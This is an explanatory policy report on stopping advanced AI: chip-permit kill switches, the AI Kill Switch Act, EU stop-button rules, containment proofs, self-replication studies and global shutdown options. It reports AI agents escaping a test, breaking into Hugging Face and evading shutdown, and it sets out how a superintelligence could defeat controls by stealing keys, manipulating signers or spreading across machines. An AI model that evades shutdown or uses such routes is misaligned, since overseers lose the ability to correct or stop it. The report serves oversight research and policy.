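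Retries make accidental stops less likely. Suppose a permit lasts three minutes and the chip requests a new one every minute, so it stops only after three failures in a row. If each request has a 0.1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chip will stop by accident about once in 1,900 years. But failures often happen together. If a damaged cable blocks messages for two hours, every retry in that time fails too, and any permit shorter than two hours runs out. To keep the chip running through such an outage, the operator needs a second route for the signal or a longer permit.

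Giving each chip a separate permit can also disrupt large training runs. If a data centre had 700,000 chips, each with a daily permit and a 0.1% chance of missing a renewal, about 700 would stop every day. A large training run uses many chips at once, and losing a few can delay the rest.

Petrie suggests permits that last for days, to leave time for repairing a broken connection. That is reasonable for a smuggled chip, which doesn't become more harmful over a few days. But days are a long time for an agent that has escaped supervision, since OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than a day.

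### Renewal without supervision

No person could approve 1,440 renewals a day, so if permission has to be renewed every minute, a machine has to do it. Petrie expected owners to automate most renewals even with longer licences, and suggested that a regulator's server could sign requests from approved chips immediately. This works for export controls, where the regulator mainly needs to know who has the chip, but not for oversight, because a server that signs every request will keep signing even when no one is supervising any more.

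An operator could use two intervals instead. A server would send the signal every minute, but only if a supervisor had confirmed within the past eight hours that somebody was watching. A run could then continue for about eight hours after supervision ended. If the system rarely failed, the supervisor might start confirming out of habit, without looking. Asking the supervisor a question about what the system had just done would make this harder, but it would also take more of the supervisor's time.

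False stops give operators a reason to prefer longer permits and automatic renewal. NVIDIA points out that its processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. CNAS would apply the licences mainly to data-centre chips, so the scanners would keep working, but a hospital could still lose access to a model running in a data centre. Power cuts would be especially disruptive because Petrie's security blocks restart with an allowance of zero. A data centre could not resume work until it got a new licence from the signer, and the network might also be down. Petrie's emergency plan is to send licences by satellite or carry them in on a storage device.

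Losing the signing keys would be worse, because every chip that depended on them would eventually stop for good. This would repeat Parity's accident on a much larger scale. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy of the keys that a thief could find.

### What a superintelligence would attack

The chip itself is probably the hardest part for an AI to defeat. A program cannot rewire the circuit it runs on, so it would need a flaw in the design or people with the right tools. Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, each designed independently, so that one flaw would not unlock them all. However, he mainly considers attacks by a secret project with about $1 billion, and a superintelligence might find flaws that such a project would miss.

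The AI could more easily target the keys. Anyone with the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's can make altered firmware look genuine. A more capable system might start by reading stored credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Petrie proposes keeping the keys in specialised secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign.

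Requiring more signatures makes the system easier to stop, both deliberately and by accident. Suppose there are three signers, each independently unavailable 1% of the time. If all three must sign, any one of them can stop the system by refusing, but about 3% of renewals fail because someone is unavailable. If any two are enough, only 0.03% fail for that reason, and a thief still needs two keys, but one worried signer cannot stop the system.

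A superintelligence might not need to steal the signing keys if it could persuade the signers to approve renewals. A valid signature proves that a key holder approved a renewal, but not that the approval was wise. The system might offer good arguments, make itself valuable or threaten the signers. They could refuse to communicate with it, but they would still need reports on its behaviour, which it might influence. Requiring more signers would force it to persuade more people, but this helps only if they judge independently.

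Signers would also face pressure to renew that doesn't depend on the AI's skill. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a company that shuts down its system loses money and competitive position. Stopping by default should help, since a permit can lapse without anyone deciding to stop the system. But once renewal is routine, a signer who withholds it has to explain why to everyone who depends on the system. This would be harder with a superintelligence, because it would be more useful than anything it replaced.

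A superintelligence could also escape the mechanism by running on chips that lack it. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and older chips stay in use long after that. Governments could try to compel firmware updates for chips already sold, or make the updates a condition of buying more. CNAS notes that the supply chain for the most advanced chips is in a few allied countries, so only those countries would have to agree on new designs. New designs would not change the chips that already exist, and a superintelligence might need fewer or older chips than its developers did if it could make its own software more efficient.

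This safeguard is most vulnerable to a superintelligent AI when people decide whether to renew permission. Automatic renewal is already a problem with a much weaker AI. Expiry would still help against a capable system that had not yet obtained a signing key, won over a signer or found other chips, but such a system would have a reason to do one of these before its supervisors became suspicious.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

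Whoever signs the permits can shut down any chip that needs one, including chips owned by a commercial rival, a foreign government or a political opponent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority approve or deny renewals based on current risk, legal status or compliance with safety rules, probably under a law or treaty. These broad criteria would give the authority a lot of discretion.

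Nvidia objects that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read the messages it protected. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust in the systems that used it.

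Proponents reply that a permit is neither secret nor a means of spying. CNAS argues that owners can prove facts about their use of a chip, such as how much computation they ran, without revealing sensitive data. Petrie thinks owners would prefer occasional licences to giving a regulator remote access to their machines. To reduce the risk of abuse, he would have several regulators sign the licences and keep chip makers out of the decision because they have commercial interests in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think the greatest advantage of governable chips is in agreements between countries, where each side could check claims about what the other's chips had done.

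The reply on surveillance is fairly convincing for the simplest designs, in which a chip sends out little more than random numbers. It would be less convincing for extensions that Petrie mentions, such as licences for particular model weights and a permanent record of each chip's activity. Nvidia's monitoring went from optional to compulsory for some customers within a year, so there is some reason to doubt promises that a system will stay minimal.

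The proponents have a weaker case on the power this would give to whoever issues the permits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends a related proposal, for chips that verify their location, by pointing out that these chips could not be disabled remotely and so have no kill switch. By that definition, a chip that stops when a distant authority withholds its permit does have a kill switch. Dividing the keys among several countries would make abuse harder, but each country would worry that the others might withhold their signatures. Governments that rely on AI for hospitals or defence may refuse to buy chips that need permits, which would leave their systems outside the scheme.

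## The AI Kill Switch Act and other legal duties to keep a system stoppable

No US federal law requires an AI company to be able to shut down its models, or gives an official clear power to order a shutdown. When the government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export controls. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that this left "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". On July 23, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917.

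### What the bill would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current U.S. cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others as a hosted service or by similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

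Both tests could miss a dangerous system. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a model that took 60 million chip-hours to develop counts as a $120 million system and qualifies, but if the price falls to $1, it counts as a $60 million system and no longer does. The revenue test counts only the past year's revenue, so a company's newest model would have none to count if officials applied the test to each model separately. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close such gaps when it updates both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

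Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, which means stopping the model from processing requests.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for milder risks. A company might slow the system, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

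A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor. They also include loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

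If DHS determined that an incident had happened, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if DHS didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

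A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied, and DHS would have to verify that it had. Such a check might have helped in July, when OpenAI found another copy running after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the maximum fine while keeping most of its revenue. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce the law, and the government would probably rely more on the courts against a company that large.

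### Whether the events of 2026 would count

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI and the Anthropic episodes. The bill's text makes this doubtful, because its definition of covered incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.

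Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal security test. OpenAI could therefore argue that the exclusion applied. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide. DHS seems to have the better argument, because the exclusion presumably exists to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

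The bill might cover OpenAI's unreleased research model, although Broadband Breakfast also reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties. That condition is part of the test for companies, and OpenAI would probably meet it through its commercial products. The test for systems depends only on the cost of computing.

The first warning is a clearer case, because the unauthorised messages and internet access that staff noticed around May 26 occurred during training, not testing. If that counted as loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about June 10, a month before the break-in. But someone would have had to recognise it as reportable, and OpenAI's responders let the test run continue in late June. A report on the break-in itself would not have been due until about August 4, more than two weeks after OpenAI began stopping the tests.

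DHS probably couldn't have used the emergency power against Anthropic's models in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a workaround is a weakness people might exploit, not a system escaping control, and the researchers found it by probing the model.

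### When nobody is watching

The bill would require a company to be able to stop a system, but not to monitor it. In July, OpenAI could already stop its agents but was slow to recognise that it should. DHS would usually learn of an incident from the company, which would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. If oversight lapsed, the company might never become aware of the incident, and the 15 days would not begin. An agent taking 1,000 actions an hour could take 360,000 within the reporting period.

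Some supporters describe the emergency power more broadly than the bill's text does. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, the government can issue an order only after finding that an incident has occurred. A credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare. An order can still come before anyone is harmed, because a system hiding from a monitor counts as an incident.

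The switch might also break without anyone noticing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a technical defect is not a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. The bill does not require regular tests, so a company might discover the defect only when it tried to shut the system down. DHS could reduce this risk by making companies practise shutting down running copies of their systems.

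The bill offers little control over models with published weights. Someone who downloads such a model and runs it privately would not be covered, because they sell no service. A cloud company that sold access to the model could be covered if it earned enough. DHS would have to consider how developers release weights when it revised the definitions, but no definition can give a developer control over copies that other people hold. Lieu based his case for urgency on closed models, arguing in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models with unpublished weights were already hacking companies without authorisation.

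### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Perez explains that under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must have a stop button or an equivalent way to halt the system safely. An amendment has postponed this duty. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

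The Act generally classifies a system as high-risk based on its use rather than its ability. A simple program that ranks job applicants would need a stop button, while a far more capable agent doing research inside an AI company might not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Article 14(4)(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Expensive to develop and run by companies with large revenue | Used in ways the Act treats as high-risk |
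| Who can stop the system | The company, or DHS by ordering the company to act | The person overseeing the system |
| Evidence needed | For a DHS order, a finding that an incident has occurred | Not specified |
| When the system may restart | Not specified | Not specified |
| Status in December 2026 | Bill in a House committee | Law, but not yet applied |

Few other laws go further. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

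### Regulating stops separately from oversight

Perez argues that the law should treat stopping an AI system as a separate subject, not as one of a human overseer's tasks. Stopping is narrower than oversight because it is meant for when ordinary safeguards have failed, but broader because it need not involve a person. Some flight-control systems can override the crew, and an AI system could similarly halt first and then summon someone. A law that relies on an overseer runs into the attention problems Bainbridge described, and the overseer can take the blame without having had real control.

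Perez thinks a law has to settle four questions: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. A kill switch addresses only the first. The June order shows why the others matter. Anthropic was able to cut off access, but it disputed the reason for doing so, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known and that other public models had comparable abilities.

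Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. That lack of technical means supports a duty to build in a way of stopping agents, although the database contains only reported incidents. OpenAI's July incident does not fit the pattern, because the company had both the means and the authority.

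Perez is right that a stop should not depend on an overseer being awake. But stopping and oversight can't be separated completely, because somebody has to choose the trigger for an automatic stop, test it and notice what it misses. Perez partly addresses this by proposing an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. He would also require a stop mechanism at each site where people can halt an agent, and would give the government emergency power over computing infrastructure, whereas orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would go only to the covered company.

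### The dispute over mandatory switches

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. Leaving that decision to developers is a serious weakness, since Anthropic disagreed with the June order and OpenAI's responders saw no need to stop the run they investigated on June 27.

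Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. According to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul thought it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. This was a fair objection to the procedure, but it doesn't apply to a bill that goes through committee.

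Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supports mandatory kill switches. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September the UK government rejected calls for one. The article's title refers to the objection that a country with a switch would still be vulnerable to superintelligences built in the United States. A British switch would do little about American systems, which is a reason to place the duty on developers in the countries where they work.

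In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January. Otherwise the bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals from other members of Congress to regulate frontier AI more broadly, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of December 4.

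Congress may not act until there is another accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes the Democratic senator Mark Warner as saying that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

### What it costs to stop

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The thresholds in the House bill would exempt most such software. But if the software relied on a covered model, shutting down the model would also disable the software, perhaps in thousands of hospitals at once. In some industries an abrupt stop is itself dangerous. Perez gives the example of chemical plants, where it can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut them down in stages.

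Under the House bill, DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and a company under an order would have to notify users where practicable. But the bill would not require a hospital to keep a backup. An earlier version of the model could serve as one, unless it had the same fault.

Milder measures are useful because officials can act on much weaker evidence. Suppose that shutting a service down for a day would cost its users $50 million, and that officials fear an incident that would cause $100 million in damage. On these costs alone, a shutdown is worthwhile if the incident is more than 50% likely. Disabling one risky ability might cost users $2 million and prevent 80% of the damage, which would be worthwhile if the incident were more than 2.5% likely.

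Greater dependence on an AI system makes a full shutdown harder to justify. If a day's shutdown cost $150 million, it would not be worthwhile even if the incident were certain. Even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh the cost of a shutdown, but whoever decides has to believe that the chance is real.

The people in charge of a system may also not want to stop it. Vermeer's point about companies' incentives applies here, and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot also emphasises that stopping is costly. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the House bill, expects that before a crisis developers will have an incentive to be able to shut down their agents, because customers will trust those who can. Both can be true, since a company may advertise its switch and still hesitate to use it. An outside authority has less to lose from a shutdown, though a government that relied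 on the same system would hesitate too.

### If the company has lost control

An emergency order works only if the company can carry it out. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, told CNN that a kill switch would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His doubt is reasonable for a system that can find the switch and work around it, and Perez accepts that a law cannot make a system reliably stoppable just by requiring it. But this is a poor reason to leave present systems without a kill switch. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, supports the House bill but says superintelligent AI will require more work.

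One power in the bill could apply earlier. If DHS believed a violation was about to occur, it could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene. The court might then stop a covered company from starting a system it had no working way to shut down. But DHS would have to know about the system in advance. It could demand documents, but companies would have to report only incidents. If the first report was that a superintelligence had already interfered with its own shutdown, a DHS order might affect only the copies the company still controlled.

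## Stopping an AI system that has spread across many computers

Some researchers argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, no matter what the law required or how well engineers prepared. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument mathematically, by proving that no program can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether that AI will harm people.

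### The proof

The proof uses a 1936 result by Alan Turing on the halting problem, which is to write a single program, a checker, that can tell whether any given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that no such checker can exist. If it did, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector would also be a perfect halting checker:

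1. Suppose somebody has written Harm(*R*, *D*). It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether program *R* will harm people when the state of the world is *D*.
2. Take any program *T* with input *I*. It runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone, but nobody knows whether it will ever finish.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
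4. HaltHarm harms people if *T* finishes, and otherwise never gets that far.
5. Harm's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* finishes. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control program that blocks an AI when it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. This program would need Harm to decide when to block the AI, and because Harm cannot exist, neither can the control program. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program an ordinary computer can, and that it can take at least one harmful action.

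Both assumptions are reasonable, but the conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. The same reasoning shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever delete a file, yet people don't need a perfect answer about every program to use computers. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate check might have an arbitrarily small error rate. The proof also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks everything it fails to clear, though this would stop some harmless programs and perhaps nearly everything useful a superintelligence might do.

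Cutting the power stops HaltHarm whether or not *T* would have finished, so it requires no prediction. The proof also depends on *T* being free to run forever. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps, so the proof does not apply to a machine that halts when its permission expires, although such a machine could still do harm before then.

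### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled, although computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before investing in a solution. He concentrates on the hardest case, a system that keeps improving itself, and thinks people will get only one attempt at controlling it. He regards confinement, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as temporary measures at best. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this is not enough when a failure could cause human extinction.

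Yampolskiy quotes a reply from Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist. Yudkowsky argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the admission "I can't see any way to do that". Much of the case for uncontrollability is of the second kind, and the lack of a proof that a problem can be solved doesn't prove it unsolvable.

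Yampolskiy's argument about partial safety is stronger, because small risks add up. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has almost a 10% chance of failing within a century. But this argument is about how reliable safeguards must be for any technology that could cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that an attempt to stop a particular AI system would fail.

Another reply, from Vermeer and Heitzenrater in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, is that a superintelligence shouldn't be treated as all but omnipotent, because it would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For instance, it could no more solve the halting problem than people can, so it couldn't perfectly predict every program that people used against it. They propose protecting infrastructure so that an attack fails wherever it comes from. *Hardening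 against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that, if this worked, it would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, and that published models would no longer threaten human survival. However, physical limits only help defenders if the AI reaches them before it achieves its goal, and nobody knows how much a superintelligence could do within them.

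### Copies on other people's machines

People can cut the power only to machines they can find and have the authority to switch off. OpenAI could stop its test agents in July 2026 because the model behind them ran on OpenAI's own computers. If a copy of the model had been running on a stranger's server, someone would have had to find the server, get its owner or a court to act, and check that nothing remained. The owner might be in another country, might not know about the copy, or might want to keep it.

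Removing most of the copies may not stop the system. Suppose there are 1,000, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding and removing each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that none do is about one in 23,000. If the survivors double in number every three days, there will be 1,000 again in about 20 days. As long as the system kept spreading at that rate, people would have to remove half of all copies every three days to keep the total from growing.

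Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a published model, it can remove the files from its website and release a corrected version, but it can't update the copies people already have or make anyone replace them. People can keep running and modifying those copies, even on a computer with no internet connection, and pass them on to others. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that such models make warning signs harder to detect, because people can use and alter them without anyone monitoring the results.

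Whoever runs a copy of an AI system can usually switch it off. A system that spread by itself would be harder to stop because it would be running without the consent of the machines' owners and might be hiding from them. If it was based on a published model, other copies would still be available for download after investigators deleted one.

### Whether AI systems can copy and sustain themselves

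To survive by spreading across many computers, an AI system would have to get access to other computers, copy itself onto them, start the copies and keep them running while people tried to remove them. There is much stronger evidence that AI systems can copy themselves than that the copies can survive for long.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that tests the component skills of self-replication separately. Its researchers concluded that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. The models had trouble passing some services' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise found that AI systems had shown the skills needed for loss of control only in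 rudimentary forms in laboratories. It judged that they could not yet combine those skills over long periods in the real world.

Later tests showed rapid progress in copying AI systems to other computers. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to install a working copy of an AI system on a deliberately vulnerable computer. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between Anthropic models released nine months apart. Because the models were told to do this, the results are weak evidence of whether they would try it unprompted.

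The search might have to extend well beyond data centres to cheap devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect such a system to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days, but they think people would struggle to stop it, since no single machine would control the others.

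Critics say the experiments don't demonstrate this. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that one model reached all eight machines in a test network in four of five trials. But those machines required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the machines were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. In another experiment, the researchers ran a medium-sized model across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

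The critics are right that the tests leave out the hardest parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly found that neither of two earlier studies, which had conflicting results, showed a system sustaining itself without human help while obtaining resources and evading detection. But the more recent tests make it unsafe to assume that self-copying will remain an obstacle for long. Unless it could make its own software much more efficient, a superintelligence might need far more hardware than a few television boxes can provide, which would leave fewer places to search.

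### A scale for how hard a harm is to interrupt

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), known as the Loss of Control Playbook, rates incidents by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an incident affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions and by halting what it has already set in motion. The report compares this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

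Shutting down every copy of an AI may not end the harm it has caused. If the AI had released an engineered virus, the epidemic would continue after the shutdown. An AI that had only slowed down some websites might do little further harm once people stopped it, even if that had taken months.

Stix and colleagues use the scales to separate three degrees of loss of control:

| Degree | How hard it is to contain | Harm |
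|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Relatively easy | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible | Great damage or suffering |
| Strict loss of control | Impossible | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction |

The boundary of $1.4 billion comes from a US government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. To place incidents on a scale from 0 to 100, Stix and colleagues convert their estimated economic cost into a score:

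score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the cost. A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about 7 points.

The idea of persistence is more useful than these measurements, because how hard an incident is to end matters most once a system has spread. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they gave each scenario the same score on both scales. Readers therefore can't use the scores to tell an expensive incident that people could end in an hour from a less expensive one that they could not end at all.

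### A nuclear pulse

Few people have studied in detail how to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three drastic methods. Vermeer assumes that the AI is, or soon will be, distributed globally and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers only methods that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to use quickly and on its own.

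The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field about tenfold, which would reduce the voltage to 50. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, so the pulse might do more damage to the power grid that supplies them than to the chips inside.

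Each nuclear detonation would produce a strong electromagnetic field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would cause enormous collateral damage, particularly to electric power. Other nuclear states would see what looked like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with their own weapons.

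Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. It would have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back, and nobody can find out beforehand whether it would. If people know where the AI is running, they would do better to cut the power to those data centres. A superintelligence could limit the damage to itself by keeping copies and equipment in shielded places. People might then destroy their own communications and electricity supply while the AI restored itself from a backup.

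### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to keep the AI from copying itself further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, and governments could combine them.

Networks find routes to one another by exchanging announcements. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

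It could more easily disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the system's root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. Software that already has the numerical addresses does not need the system.

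The third way is to physically disconnect equipment. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain, and he considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

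A partial shutdown would slow copying more than communication. Sending one terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Short messages between copies would still arrive almost at once. A shutdown could therefore delay a system that was still spreading, but would do much less against one that already had all the copies it needed.

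Shutting down the internet would do serious harm, because banks, factories, emergency services and armed forces depend on it. None of the shutdown methods would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still have to organise that without the internet. Vermeer also doubts that losing routes or domain names would hinder a very capable AI for long, because people built these for their own convenience and the AI might set up its own routes. A superintelligence could anticipate a shutdown and give each copy instructions in advance, so that the copies wouldn't need to communicate.

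### AI sent against the rogue system

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would enter the computers running the rogue AI and remove it. It is the only measure Vermeer considers that is designed to find and delete the copies.

Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin would both have to break into other people's computers and reach as many machines as the rogue AI. Hunter/killer AI would have one advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could take from scattered machines. Both tools would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. But vermin would slow or disable the computers they occupied, including ones that hospitals and power companies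 needed, and either tool might become a second system that nobody could stop. Designers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. He mainly doubts whether a hunter could be both strong enough to win and restricted enough for people to control. This doubt grows with the opponent's ability. A hunter that could defeat a superintelligence might have to be one itself, and its owners would then need a way to stop it. If they already knew how to control such a system, they could have used that knowledge on the original superintelligence.

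Vermeer suggests using the options in layers, starting with AI tools that hunt for copies of the system, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion as a last resort. These layers would interfere with each other. The AI tools need the network to reach infected computers, so a shutdown would protect any copies they hadn't yet found. A pulse could destroy the data centres the tools run on.

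He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so prevention is essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He is pessimistic about the tools partly because he deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres, which no country could apply everywhere alone. Governments that had agreed on a plan could each take these measures at home, with far less damage than a pulse would cause. This would be the best chance of stopping a system that depended on large data centres. It would work less well against a system that could run on household devices or had persuaded some governments to leave it running.

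### What officials could not establish or agree on

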